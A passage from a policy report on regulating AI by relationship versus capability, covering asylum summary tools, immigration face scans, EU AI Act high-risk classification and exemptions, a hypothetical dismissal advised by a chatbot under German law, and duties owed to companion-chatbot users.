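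Prisoners hear a warning that their calls are recorded, but they cannot choose another phone company, so continuing the call is poor evidence of consent. The mothers and children they call are recorded too, though they are not serving sentences. Families may also pay for the monitoring. In October 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which caps the price of prison calls, voted to let companies recover more of their security costs through those prices. A relationship-based rule could set who may read a transcript, how long the prison may keep it and whether a prisoner may respond to it before losing privileges. The developer of the underlying model could do little about any of this.

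### Asylum interviews in summary

Britain's Home Office, which decides asylum claims, has tested two tools built on language models. One summarises interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. The other searches and summarises official guidance on conditions in applicants' home countries. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compared officials who had the tools with others who did not, between May and December 2024.

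Officials reviewed a transcript 23 minutes (32%) faster with the summaries, and the search tool saved 37 minutes a case. The pilots were small, though. The summary tool's figures come from 334 cases that used the tool and 95 that didn't, and officials logged their own times.

Technical specialists had read every summary first and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or left information out. Officials handled those cases in the usual way. Only 26 officials answered the survey, and 23% of them, about six people, were not fully confident in the summaries they received. Fewer than half thought the summary gave the right amount of information, and some complained that they couldn't check its points quickly because it didn't show where in the transcript each one came from.

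The Home Office checked a sample of decisions and found similar quality with and without the tool. That is mildly reassuring, but specialists had already removed the bad summaries. Without that screening, roughly one in eleven summaries could be faulty. An official who relies on a faulty summary may refuse someone because it left out the threat she described, and reading the whole transcript as well would cancel the time saved. The Home Office acknowledges that the pilot was also too small to show whether the tool's effect differed between most groups of applicants.

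The summary tool was not yet in operational use when a minister gave the answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. The search tool is available to all asylum decision-makers, according to *Automating the hostile environment*, a policy paper from the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group. Ministers stress that officials cannot use either tool to decide a claim. But lawyers, in an opinion reported by the immigration law news service EIN, argue that both tools do more than file or index because they create new text for the official to consider. They think this could give applicants grounds to challenge decisions. Applicants would first need to know that a tool was used, and SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system* notes that the Home Office does not tell them. The Home Office also refused to release its equality assessment of the summary tool, according to Computing's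 *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*.

EU law might not treat the summary tool any more strictly. The migration section of the Commission's draft guidelines exempts a system that produces neutral summaries of interviews, as long as it doesn't suggest outcomes or next steps. A system loses the exemption if it adds something the applicant never said. Language models do this by accident, but the exemption depends on what the provider intends the tool to do, so accidental additions may not end it.

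### A face scan on the street

American immigration agents use a more intrusive tool, a phone app called Mobile Fortify that lets them photograph someone's face and search government databases for a match. The Department of Homeland Security had deployed it by mid-2025. According to an internal document obtained by the news site 404 Media, people cannot refuse a scan, and the department keeps the photographs for 15 years, even those of American citizens. Congressman Bennie Thompson said officials had told his committee that agents could treat a match as definitive and disregard a birth certificate.

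A person stopped on the pavement has no pending application, lease or contract with the immigration agency. Her relationship with the agent begins with the stop and may end in a detention centre within the hour. Any protection has to exist before the scan, because she can't leave, see the database or appeal on the spot. Federal guidance requires an agency to complete an impact assessment before such high-impact uses of AI. Yet *Wired* reported that the department's January 2026 inventory of AI uses listed the app as deployed while the immigration agency's assessment was still unfinished. The guidance rightly covered this use, but the department it bound also decided when to comply.

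### What the AI Act lists

The AI Act covers all three settings in Annex III, its list of high-risk uses. The last column gives examples of uses that the Commission's draft guidelines would leave off the list.

| Area | Listed uses | Outside the list |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Admission and placement; grading that counts towards a final result; choosing a level of education; detecting cheating during tests | Checking homework for plagiarism; watching corridors for bullying |
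| Law enforcement | Predicting who will become a victim; lie detection; judging the reliability of evidence; predicting offending; profiling people during investigations | Scoring neighbourhoods for crime; detecting "unusual" movements on camera |
| Migration, asylum and borders | Lie detection; assessing the risk a person poses; examining applications; detecting or identifying people | Forecasting migration flows; sensing a disturbance in a detention centre without tracking anyone |

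The entry on victims includes software that estimates how much danger a woman faces from a violent partner, since a score that is too low may leave her without police protection. American constitutional law gave Joshua DeShaney no comparable protection. The list therefore covers people the state fails to protect as well as those it pursues.

Most of the exclusions follow the principle that a system isn't high-risk if it doesn't assess an individual. This makes sense for staffing forecasts, but less sense for neighbourhood crime scores, because police act on them by stopping the people who live there. If the same system scored the residents individually, it would be high-risk.

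The Act's ban on certain crime predictions mainly protects people the police have no reason to suspect, and prisoners get a weaker safeguard. The ban covers predictions that a person will offend when the predictions rest solely on profiling or personality traits. In its guidelines, the Commission considers that predictions about people in custody usually fall outside the ban, because verifiable facts already link those people to a crime. A prison may therefore use prior convictions, violence inside the prison and even socio-economic data to predict whether a prisoner will reoffend, if it meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

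There is a similar gap in the rules on lie detection. Legislators banned emotion inference at work and in education because of unequal power, but a consular official may use software that analyses a visa applicant's voice for signs of lying. The law classes this software as high-risk. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* page describes these applicants as often particularly vulnerable and dependent on the authorities' decisions.

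### Where the state exempts itself

The widest exception concerns national security. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, the Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever carries out the work, so a company working for an intelligence service is exempt too. The word "exclusively" limits the exception somewhat. If police and an intelligence service share a system, the draft guidelines treat it as high-risk, though only the police have to meet a deployer's duties. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* points out that national security is hard to separate from public security, which EU law does cover, and that other laws may narrow the exception. Until a court settles the boundary, each government will largely decide for itself what counts as national security.

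A second exception limits what the public can learn. Public bodies normally have to record their use of high-risk systems in a public, searchable EU database. Under the European Commission's *Article 49*, entries for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section open only to the Commission and certain national authorities. Those entries also omit the description of the data a system uses and how it works, and police forces don't have to enter a summary of their fundamental rights assessment. Secrecy can be justified for an active investigation, because suspects who knew about a system could adapt to it, but it is much harder to justify for software that helps an official examine visa files.

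The third exception concerns facial recognition and similar tools that identify people at a distance. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. A stadium using such a system to spot banned fans would have to follow this rule, but police, border and asylum authorities are exempt where the double check is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match could lead to an asylum seeker being detained, which is far worse than a football fan losing an afternoon.

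Statewatch's *Automating Authority* adds that AI in the EU's large policing and migration databases is exempt until 2030, and it traces several exceptions to lobbying by police forces. Statewatch obtained a document in which an informal body of senior police officers claimed that its work had "triggered important changes" in national governments' position, including on how to classify systems and whether police must publish the ones they use. Other industries also lobby, but the police were lobbying their own governments, which also had an interest in the outcome, and the people affected included foreigners who cannot vote in the EU.

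This suggests that relationship rules are weakest where the powerful party can exempt itself. The Act's drafters cited the unequal power of police and border authorities to justify strict requirements, then relaxed those requirements for the same authorities. The duties owed to prisoners under *Estelle* have lasted since 1976 partly because a prison department cannot amend the constitution.

### Courts and inspectors

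Courts can enforce older and higher law against an exemption from data protection rules. Britain's 2018 data protection law let the Home Office refuse people their personal data where disclosure would harm immigration control. Open Rights Group and the3million, which represents EU citizens in Britain, challenged this exemption, and in 2021 the Court of Appeal held that it lacked the safeguards the GDPR requires. The government rewrote the exemption, lost again in 2023, and added more safeguards in 2024. An immigrant can now expect the Home Office to weigh her interests before it refuses to show her a file. But the exemption remains, and improving it took almost six years.

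Judges can also examine a tool's results. American immigration officers use a risk assessment program to help decide whether to detain people while their cases continue. In 2017 the agency changed the program so that it never recommended release. In New York, the share of low-risk people whom officers released fell from about 47% to 3%. In 2020 a federal judge found that this practice probably broke the law and ordered the agency to consider each person individually. The judge did not have to assess any advanced technology, because the agency had simply removed release from the program's possible recommendations. The same year, the British Home Office dropped a program that sorted visa applicants partly by nationality, shortly before a legal challenge by campaigners reached court.

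All of these cases needed someone who knew about the tool and could find a lawyer. In the United States, a 1996 federal law also generally bars prisoners from suing over prison conditions until they have gone through the prison's own complaints procedure. A prisoner who misses a short internal deadline can lose the right to sue.

Inspectors can act without a complaint. In April 2024 Greece's data protection authority fined the country's migration ministry €175,000 over two systems in its reception centres for asylum seekers, few of whom could have brought the case themselves. One system combined cameras and drones with software that analysed behaviour, and the other controlled entry with fingerprints. The authority found that the ministry had not properly assessed the effect on residents' privacy, and gave it three months to comply.

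The AI Act builds on this model. Each country must have its data protection authority, or an equally independent body, supervise the AI systems used in policing, border control and asylum. That body can see the non-public register and demand the technical documents, though police and immigration authorities that develop their own systems may keep the documents on their premises and admit only staff with security clearance. This oversight makes secrecy towards the public more tolerable, provided the inspectors have enough staff who can understand what they see.

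Prisons also have inspectors. Countries that have joined the Optional Protocol to the UN Convention against Torture must let independent monitors visit any place of detention, see its records and speak to detainees in private. Most EU countries have joined, and monitors who already read medical logs and complaint files could ask for the output of a risk-scoring program on the same visit. The United States has not joined. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed nearly all the staff of its civil rights office and of the ombudsman for immigration detention, which investigated complaints from people the department's officers detained. After a lawsuit, the department said the offices, which Congress had created, would continue in some form. The Greek ministry could not dismiss its regulator's staff in this way, because EU law requires Greece to have a data protection authority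 and forbids the government to direct its work.

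## What happens when one general-purpose model is used in every setting?

A prison monitor can ask to see the output of a risk-scoring program because the prison bought it for that one job. The monitor has much less to ask for when an officer uses a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, because the officer might use the same account to edit a letter and to ask which prisoners look dangerous.

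The EU's AI Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, the use its provider describes, which is difficult when one model is used in every setting. The provider has to settle the classification before it puts the system on the market. That works for a CV-ranking program, whose customers will all use it to rank CVs, but users of a general-purpose assistant can put it to many uses the provider didn't foresee.

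Small differences in how a model is used can separate a high-risk use from a harmless one. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a chatbot that gives a benefits official a claimant's age can be exempt from the strict rules, while one that answers legal questions about the claimant's case is high-risk. An official could ask a general assistant both questions within a minute. The Commission would also exempt a tool that writes a job description from a recruiter's own list of qualifications, but not one that draws up the list itself. Most people who ask an assistant for a job description probably let it choose the qualifications.

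### Two warnings from 2023

Within months of ChatGPT's release, Natali Helberger and Nicholas Diakopoulos argued in *ChatGPT and the AI Act* (2023) that generative AI differs from the systems the Act's drafters had in mind because it is not built for a particular context and is so easy to use on a huge scale. Users decide what it is for, so a provider cannot list its purposes or assess their risks in advance. Helberger and Diakopoulos proposed a separate category for such systems, whose providers would have to keep looking for systemic risks, as EU law already requires of the largest online platforms.

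In *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (2023), Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer criticised the version of the EU's AI Act that national governments had agreed on in December 2022. It would have applied high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that somebody might use for a high-risk purpose, unless the provider had excluded all such uses in good faith. Developers would have had to manage the risks of every conceivable use. Hacker, Engel and Mauer thought this was close to impossible and would probably favour the largest companies. They wanted most high-risk duties to depend on how a system is actually used, with developers and users obliged to share what they know.

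Legislators eventually wrote a separate chapter that gave model developers duties they could fulfil, but it did not settle how to classify an assistant that a company sells for every purpose.

### The Commission's draft answer

Under paragraph 12 of the general principles in the European Commission's draft guidelines, the assessment starts with how a provider presents its product, including in instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policies, advertising and technical documents. If these present a system as broadly usable and do not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would count those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, and the whole system would be high-risk. This would apply particularly where high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do. Banning them in the terms of service would not prevent this classification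 if the marketing contradicts the ban.

AI companies' existing usage policies would probably not count as exclusions. OpenAI's policy of October 2025, for instance, barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas like employment, education and migration without human review. A manager who reads the assistant's answer before acting on it complies with that policy. But in the Commission's view, human involvement does not change a system's classification, so the policy permits uses that the Act treats as high-risk.

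A provider whose assistant became high-risk in this way might have to manage its risks in marking exams, assessing asylum claims and scoring borrowers. The objection that Hacker, Engel and Mauer raised in 2023 applies here too. The obvious way to avoid this is to rule out high-risk uses in every document and stop advertising them. That would cost the provider some business, because many providers name recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions in their marketing, as DLA Piper (2026) points out. According to the law firm William Fry's commentary, *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), sellers of office assistants likewise need to back their contractual exclusions with some practical measures.

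The main benefit of paragraph 12 is that it makes a provider either accept the duties that come with selling its assistant to personnel departments or give up that market in writing. It does much less about customers who ignore the exclusion.

The legal basis for paragraph 12 of the guidelines is also open to challenge. The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies and treats reasonably foreseeable misuse as outside that purpose, but paragraph 12 lets foreseeability help decide what the provider intended. The guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could take a narrower view.

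Paragraph 75 of the guidelines, in the part on Annex III, covers *agents*, programs that use a model to carry out a task in several steps, often with other software. Suppose a company uses one agent to collect sales figures, another to summarise customers' complaints and a third to list the staff whose results have fallen. The first two might be exempt if they worked alone, since they only prepare material. But the three together influence decisions about individual people, so the Commission would treat them as one high-risk system. Under paragraph 76, an agent that only books the meeting room would stay exempt, provided it is genuinely separable and does not contribute to the decision.

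This works if somebody has configured the agents for a purpose. But a capable general agent working on a request can decide for itself to search the company's messages, open a spreadsheet and start a second agent. No vendor designed that combination, and its only purpose came from the employee who typed the request.

### What industry and campaigners asked for

The Commission closed its consultation on the draft guidelines on 23 July 2026, a month later than planned. Borak (2026) reported in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* that business groups feared the guidelines would classify general-purpose AI as high-risk.

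BSA, a trade association of business software companies, argues in *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026) that paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft guidelines turns the intended-purpose test into a capability test. That is partly right, since the paragraph does refer to what a system can do. BSA also complains that no provider can technically prevent every foreseeable high-risk use, but the Commission has not asked for that. It asks for limits that are clear, concrete and consistent across a provider's materials. BSA's earlier submission, *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), more usefully asks for examples of contract terms and product documents that would be enough, which the draft does not give.

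BSA objects that under paragraph 75, a company making a low-risk component could end up with high-risk duties because a customer built the component into something else. The worry is reasonable, since the paragraph does not say who counts as the provider of the combined system. The Commission could address it by adding a sentence that makes whoever assembled the system responsible for it.

The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe (CDT Europe), a digital rights group, worried more about systems falling outside the rules. According to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*, it warned of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's output while formally remaining responsible for the decision. It also asked the Commission to specify when a company that uses AI takes on the duties of a provider. BSA says any customer who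 puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use should be responsible for it. Article 25 of the Act governs this shift in responsibility, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on it.

The Commission has said it will adopt the final guidelines on high-risk systems by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide from the compliance software company Secure Privacy. The Commission had not published them by early December.

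### "Which two should I dismiss?"

Suppose it is 2028, when the Act's duties on high-risk uses apply, and a company in Germany with 80 employees and a works council has to cut two of the twelve posts in its sales team. The sales manager logs in to a general-purpose AI assistant with a private account, pastes in the team's appraisals and asks it to correct the grammar. He then asks which two people he should dismiss. The assistant names two and gives reasons. The manager rewords the reasons and sends them to the personnel department without mentioning the assistant.

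The first request is not high-risk under the Act, because the Commission would exempt an assistant that polishes evaluations managers have already finished. The second is high-risk, because the Act's employment entries cover dismissals, including redundancies. The Commission would apply those entries even where a person formally makes the decision but relies significantly on the system's output. No exemption is available, because evaluating people's performance from their personal data is profiling.

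The model's developer has met its obligations before the manager uses the model. If the model poses systemic risk, those obligations include testing it for dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. The developer breaks none of these rules when the model gives a bad recommendation about a salesperson, because that is not one of the dangers it must test for.

Whether the high-risk duties apply depends on documents that nobody in the sales team has read. If the provider has marketed the assistant for all kinds of office work without consistent limits, it is high-risk under paragraph 12. The provider must then meet the full requirements, and the company has a deployer's duties, including telling staff and their representatives before using it.

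If the provider has clearly excluded personnel decisions everywhere, the assistant is not high-risk when the manager opens it. But under Article 25(1)(c), anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The company would then have to document software it did not build, check it for bias and register it.

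No company will do all this for one question, so in practice the rule leads companies to forbid the question. A ban is sensible, but it gives the company little reason to find out whether its managers obey. It is also unclear whether one prompt changes a system's purpose, and whether the company is responsible if a manager breaks its policy. Article 25 is much better suited to a business that repackages a chatbot as a personnel tool than to a manager who uses a chatbot in a browser.

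*Data protection law* is relevant to the case in several ways. The GDPR's Article 22, on automated decisions, could apply if the manager relied heavily on the assistant's answer and the personnel department merely approved it. Pasting the data into the assistant is a simpler breach, because a company needs a contract with any firm that processes its staff's data on its behalf, and a private consumer account does not provide one. The dismissed employees can also ask who has received their data. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that people are generally entitled to know the actual recipients, so a complete answer would name the AI company, but the personnel department can't name it if it doesn't know about the pasting.

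The works council's right to approve monitoring devices probably covers an assistant that ranks staff. Germany's Federal Labour Court held in 1984 that software can count as a monitoring device even if people enter the performance data by hand. The council could therefore have insisted on an agreement if the company had bought the assistant for its managers. It has a weaker claim against a manager who uses the assistant in secret, because the company has not introduced it. But German employers must also consult the works council and explain their reasons before every dismissal, or the dismissal is void, so the council will at least see the two names and the reworded reasons.

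*Dismissal law* requires the dismissals to be justified. When a company of this size cuts posts, it must compare employees in similar jobs who have been there more than six months, and choose whom to dismiss based on length of service, age, dependants and severe disability. It may keep particular people for their skills or performance, but it may not just dismiss the two with the worst appraisals, which is roughly what the assistant suggested. An employee is entitled to the reasons for the selection if she asks, and she has three weeks to challenge the dismissal in court. If the selection was wrong, the dismissal is invalid, though many such cases are settled with a payment. The judge can decide the case without knowing that the manager used AI.

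| Rule | Who owes what | Who would find out |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on the model | Developer: documentation, and tests for systemic risks | Nobody, since these duties do not concern the dismissals |
| High-risk duties, assistant sold without clear limits | Provider: full requirements; company: oversight, logs, notice to staff | A regulator could check the provider's documents, but would not see the conversation |
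| High-risk duties, personnel decisions clearly excluded | Company, possibly: the provider's full requirements | Hardly anyone, unless the manager admits it |
| Data protection | Company: a contract with the AI company, an answer about recipients, genuine human decisions | An employee who asks, if the company knows |
| Co-determination over monitoring | Company: an agreement before it introduces the tool | The works council, if the company introduces it openly |
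| Dismissal law | Company: consultation on each dismissal and a lawful selection | The employee, the works council and the court, without knowing about the assistant |

Dismissal law protects the two employees best because it depends least on anyone discovering the manager's conversation with the assistant. Protection against discrimination is weaker. If the assistant marked a woman down because her appraisal mentioned parental leave, she would have to present facts that suggest discrimination before the employer had to disprove it. The most useful evidence would be a conversation she doesn't know about, and German civil procedure gives her no general right to search the employer's records. Protection also varies by country. Under employment at will, a manager in Texas could act on the same advice without needing a valid reason for dismissal, although discrimination law would still apply.

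### The Hamburg ruling on private accounts

In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court ruled on what German works councils can do about staff who use ChatGPT through private accounts. A company had unblocked ChatGPT, encouraged its staff to use it and published guidelines on its intranet, but staff had to open their own accounts and pay any costs. The group's works council asked the court to make the company block ChatGPT and withdraw the guidelines until the two sides reached an agreement.

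The court refused. It accepted that OpenAI might record what each person did, but the employer could not see those records and so could not use them to monitor anyone. The web browser also recorded staff activity, but the works council had already signed an agreement about browsers. The court treated the guidelines as instructions on how to do the work, which an employer may give without the council's consent.

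The reasoning follows the wording of the law, which protects staff against being watched by their employer, but its effect is odd. The company got whatever productivity ChatGPT offered, while its staff paid for the accounts, sent their data to an outside firm and had less say than they would have had over a company licence. If the company had paid for accounts whose logs its administrators could read, the works council would very probably have had a right to an agreement.

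The ruling is less helpful to the sales manager's company than it looks. In Hamburg, the employees whose data were at stake used ChatGPT themselves, and their employer saw nothing. The sales manager uses the assistant to evaluate other people and reads the result as a representative of the employer. A court could therefore decide differently, particularly if the company knew about the practice and tolerated it. The Hamburg decision also came from a court of first instance in urgent proceedings, so other courts need not follow it.

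### AI use that employers don't see

Staff often use AI at work without their employer arranging it. Microsoft and LinkedIn surveyed 31,000 people in 31 countries for their *2024 Work Trend Index* and found that 78% of those who used AI at work brought their own tools. Both companies sell AI to offices and benefit from showing demand for it, but a larger academic survey found similar behavior. Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, with the consulting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). Almost half of the employees who used AI said they had broken company policy in doing so, and more than half had hidden their use or presented AI-generated work as their own.

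Employers report less private AI use than workers do. Bitkom, a German digital industry association, reported in October 2025 that 8% of companies believed the use of private AI tools was widespread among their staff, twice the share of a year earlier. Surveys of employers and workers ask different questions, so the gap between them does not measure how much employers miss, but it is too wide for a works council to assume that its company has a complete list of the AI in use.

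The sales manager's question is also plausible. Resume Builder, an American careers website, polled 1,342 managers in 2025. About six in ten said they used AI in decisions about the people who reported to them, and most of these had used it to help decide on layoffs or dismissals. More than a fifth often let it make the final decision, and about two-thirds had received no formal training in managing people with AI. ChatGPT was the most common tool. An online poll by a company seeking press coverage is a poor guide to exact percentages, but it suggests that the practice is not rare.

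These findings affect how to read surveys such as the Eurobarometer, in which firms said they had fully automated almost no decisions. A personnel director can give that answer honestly while several managers are asking a chatbot whom to promote. The firm may own no algorithmic management software, so an inspector who checked its purchase records would find no sign of this.

Banning private accounts without offering an alternative may only make staff more secretive. A company account gives the employer a contract with the AI provider and usually some control over the data. It may also produce logs that would let the employer see the sales manager's question and everyone else's, so the works council should have a say in who may read them.

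### Each side knows half

The company knows that the two salespeople cannot easily find other jobs, that one was on parental leave and that a manager who dislikes conflict wrote the appraisals, but it does not know how the model weighs such details. The model's developer can test the model on thousands of cases, but it does not know that anyone has asked about these twelve people. The company and the developer each need some of the other's knowledge to judge the recommendation properly.

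Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act is meant to narrow this gap. It obliges developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that plan to build the model into their own AI systems. The documentation must help those companies understand what the model can and cannot do. An annex to the Act lists the minimum contents:

- the tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of system that can include it
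- the policy on acceptable use, the licence and the release date
- the model's architecture, its number of parameters and the formats it accepts and produces
- the technical requirements for integrating it
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the developer selected them

Developers that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also commit to answering requests for further information, normally within 14 days. This helps a software firm that wants to build a recruitment program. But the minimum list of information does not include test results, so the firm could receive everything on it and still not know whether the model tends to rate people lower after parental leave.

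The sales manager's company may receive even less. Article 53(1)(b) benefits companies that build AI systems, while a company that only uses an assistant relies on what the assistant's provider chooses or is obliged to tell it. If the assistant is high-risk, the provider must supply instructions on its accuracy, limits and oversight. A provider that has excluded the assistant's use for personnel decisions need not supply these instructions.

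Article 25 makes the problem worse in the second case. When a company takes on the provider's duties, the original provider must normally cooperate and hand over the information the company needs. But it does not have to hand over the documentation if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The exclusions that paragraph 12 encourages would therefore help a provider avoid both high-risk status and the duty to help a customer who ignores the exclusions. This is fair to the provider, but it leaves the company with the provider's duties and no right to the documentation that would help it meet them.

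Sending information from customers to providers also raises privacy problems. BSA argues that providers may have no effective view of how customers use a general-purpose system, and for the most part they shouldn't have one. A developer could detect dismissal decisions by scanning its users' conversations, but it would then be reading the appraisals of people who had never agreed to this.

Hacker, Engel and Mauer suggested borrowing from American litigation, where each side can demand relevant documents from the other and a judge can protect trade secrets. This could work for a dispute over one dismissal, since it would reveal information only when someone had reason to ask. Companies can also learn a good deal without the developer's help. The personnel department could give the assistant invented appraisals that differ only in a name or a period of leave, ask for a ranking fifty times and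 compare the answers. This would take an afternoon, but only a company that knows its managers use the assistant would think to do it.

### Five tests on one dismissal

In this case, the relationship rules are German dismissal law, co-determination and data protection law, and the capability rules are the AI Act's duties on model developers. The five tests from the start of the report give the following results.

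| Test | Relationship rules | Capability rules |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Strong: they cover the dismissal whatever tool the manager used | Weak: they cover the model, but not this harm |
| Technical change | Strong: a better model changes nothing in dismissal law | Weak: updating the threshold would not add a duty about dismissals |
| Evasion | Mixed: a private account hides the tool but not the dismissal | Strong: the manager cannot take the model outside the rules |
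| A duty-holder who can act | Mixed: the company can reverse the decision but not examine the model | Mixed: the developer can correct the model but not the decision |
| Remedy | Strong in Germany | None for the employees |

The high-risk rules fit neither column because they depend on use. They would do well on coverage, since dismissal is a listed use, but badly on evasion, since the duties depend partly on the provider's documents and almost entirely on someone noticing the conversation.

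The capability rules do better on evasion mainly because they impose no duties on the manager. Their result on the fourth test deserves more weight than the employees' own case suggests. If the model marks people down for parental leave, it may do so for every manager who asks a similar question, in thousands of companies. A German court can reinstate one saleswoman without learning that the same model gave the same advice elsewhere. The developer could find the pattern and train it out of the model, which would help people who never go to court. Model developers' current duties do not require them to look for such patterns.

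To use the remedy in the last row, the saleswoman also has to act within three weeks, and she is more likely to do so if a works council or union tells her about the deadline. Her colleagues on fixed-term contracts have less protection if the manager asks the assistant whose contract to let lapse. The Commission counts non-renewal driven by AI as a termination, but German dismissal law generally does not protect an employee whose valid fixed-term contract expires.

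## Which unequal relationships do the current rules miss?

German law protected the saleswoman because legislators recognised long ago that employers hold power over their staff. No comparable tradition protects someone who talks to a chatbot about her divorce every evening. The law mostly treats her as a customer who can go elsewhere, since she is not the chatbot company's employee, pupil or patient.

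### People who confide in a chatbot

A chatbot user can stop using the product whenever she likes, but a rival product won't have her past conversations. If the chatbot's replies change, she can't find out why, and nobody at the company has to reconsider the change. She has probably never met another user.

*Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) describes how some users reported a sense of loss when OpenAI toned down ChatGPT's simulated emotion. The company restored the features after they complained. Replika, an app that offers an artificial friend or partner, had similar trouble when it tried to reduce dependence. OpenAI's users got the features back only because the company chose to give in, much as Pettit's doorkeeper may choose to leave a door open.

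Most users are not helpless. According to Fraser and colleagues, people typically know that they are talking to software, and many use it alongside human relationships. But some have died after intense exchanges with a chatbot, including Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had a long romantic exchange with one on Character.AI. Such cases don't establish how often chatbots contribute to suicide, but they matter because OpenAI's figures imply more than a million conversations about suicide a week.

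### Doctors, lawyers and chatbot companies

A *fiduciary* is someone who manages something valuable for another person and must put that person's interests first, as a trustee does with an inheritance. *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (Balkin, 2014) applied the idea to personal information. Doctors, lawyers and accountants are already information fiduciaries, because they may not use what clients tell them against those clients. A doctor who sells a patient's secret generally cannot defend the sale as free speech, though a stranger with no professional duty might.

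Balkin, an American constitutional lawyer, proposed that some online companies should owe a similar duty, adjusted to the service they provide. The duty would be based on the trust and dependence a service creates, not the company's size, so even a small companion app could owe it.

Richards and Hartzog's *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) gives four conditions for such a duty:

- The company invites people to trust it.
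- They become vulnerable by exposing themselves to it.
- It controls their online experience and the processing of their data.
- They do in fact trust it with what they reveal.

A companion chatbot arguably meets these conditions more clearly than the social networks that prompted the proposal. If the duty applied, the chatbot's provider could not design the product or use people's data in ways that conflict with users' best interests, and users could not waive the duty by clicking "I agree".

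Loyalty can also mean obedience, as when a lawyer follows a client's unwise instructions. Richards and Hartzog prefer the "best interests" version, under which a trustee can refuse to buy a teenager a sports car. The choice matters for chatbots because a lonely user may ask for constant agreement, which an obedient chatbot would give. The "best interests" version invites paternalism, since a company would judge what is good for an adult. Richards and Hartzog limit that risk by applying the duty only to what people entrust to the company.

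### Loyal to users or to shareholders?

In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, Khan and Pozen doubt that a company like Facebook could be loyal in this sense. Its directors already owe duties to shareholders, and what benefits users often costs shareholders money. Its paying customers are advertisers, so it has little financial reason to put users first. Khan and Pozen also fear that calling such companies fiduciaries would distract legislators from the companies' market dominance and business model.

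The legal part of the objection has a good answer. In *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021), Tuch replies that corporate law would require directors to comply with duties to users. Richards and Hartzog compare these duties to the minimum wage, which also reduces profits without putting directors in breach of their duty to shareholders. In *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020), Balkin also argues that the two sets of duties are compatible, and adds that the model does not replace competition law.

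A company that profits from long conversations has an incentive to interpret a duty of loyalty narrowly. Subscriptions remove the advertiser's influence but still reward the company for keeping users attached. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model law from three American campaign groups, would ban advertising based on users' chats and restrict profiling. Such rules remove part of the conflict of interest, whereas a duty of loyalty relies on managers to resist it.

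### What companion chatbot laws require

American states have mostly passed narrower rules. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that all twelve states with companion bot laws require providers to disclose that users are talking to AI and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The table shows how some of the laws differ.

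| Law | Who gets the main protection | Distinctive rules |
|---|---|---|
| New York, in force since November 2025 | All users | A reminder at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human |
| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Mostly minors | Reminders to take a break; measures against sexually explicit material |
| California, signed in September 2026 | Minors | Time limits, safety plans and alerts to parents |
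| New York, from January 2027 | Under-18s | Ban on twelve "unsafe" features, including simulated emotions and flattery |
| Connecticut, from 2027 | Minors | Ban on offering a chatbot that is foreseeably capable of listed harmful interactions |

Small differences in wording decide which products these laws cover. Fraser and colleagues point out that California's 2025 law exempts software used *only* for purposes such as productivity, so it appears to cover ChatGPT. New York's 2025 law exempts products *primarily* designed and marketed for such purposes, so it is unclear whether it covers ChatGPT. Yet Adam Raine, the California teenager after whom the state named its September law, used ChatGPT before his death in 2025.

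Most of the stricter duties depend on the user's age, so they treat vulnerability as a personal trait rather than a result of the user's position in a relationship. Under New York's 2025 law, a woman going through a divorce is regularly reminded that the chatbot is not human, which she already knows, and gets a referral if she mentions suicide. The *People-First Chatbot Bill* would protect adults too, and make providers liable for injuries their chatbots cause even if the providers had taken all reasonable care.

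Connecticut's rule has a capability trigger, and so does Australia's online safety code, which covers services able to generate harmful content. Both depend on whether a particular product can produce a particular kind of harm, not on training compute. A regulator can test this by using the product, so it is a more practical measure than general capability, though testing single replies may miss dependence that builds up over months.

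### Schools and employers as the weaker party

A school has power over its pupils but may have little over the developer whose model runs its tutoring service. The developer can raise prices, withdraw the model in the middle of term, or change how it marks essays. Governments can interrupt access too, as the United States did in June 2026 with its export controls on Anthropic's models.

Schools and employers can protect themselves better than individual chatbot users can. They can sign contracts, compare suppliers and speak collectively by buying jointly. But switching suppliers is harder than it looks. The EU's Data Act requires cloud services to help customers move their data to a competitor, but the competitor's model may give the same essay a different mark, so a school would have to test the new model and retrain its teachers.

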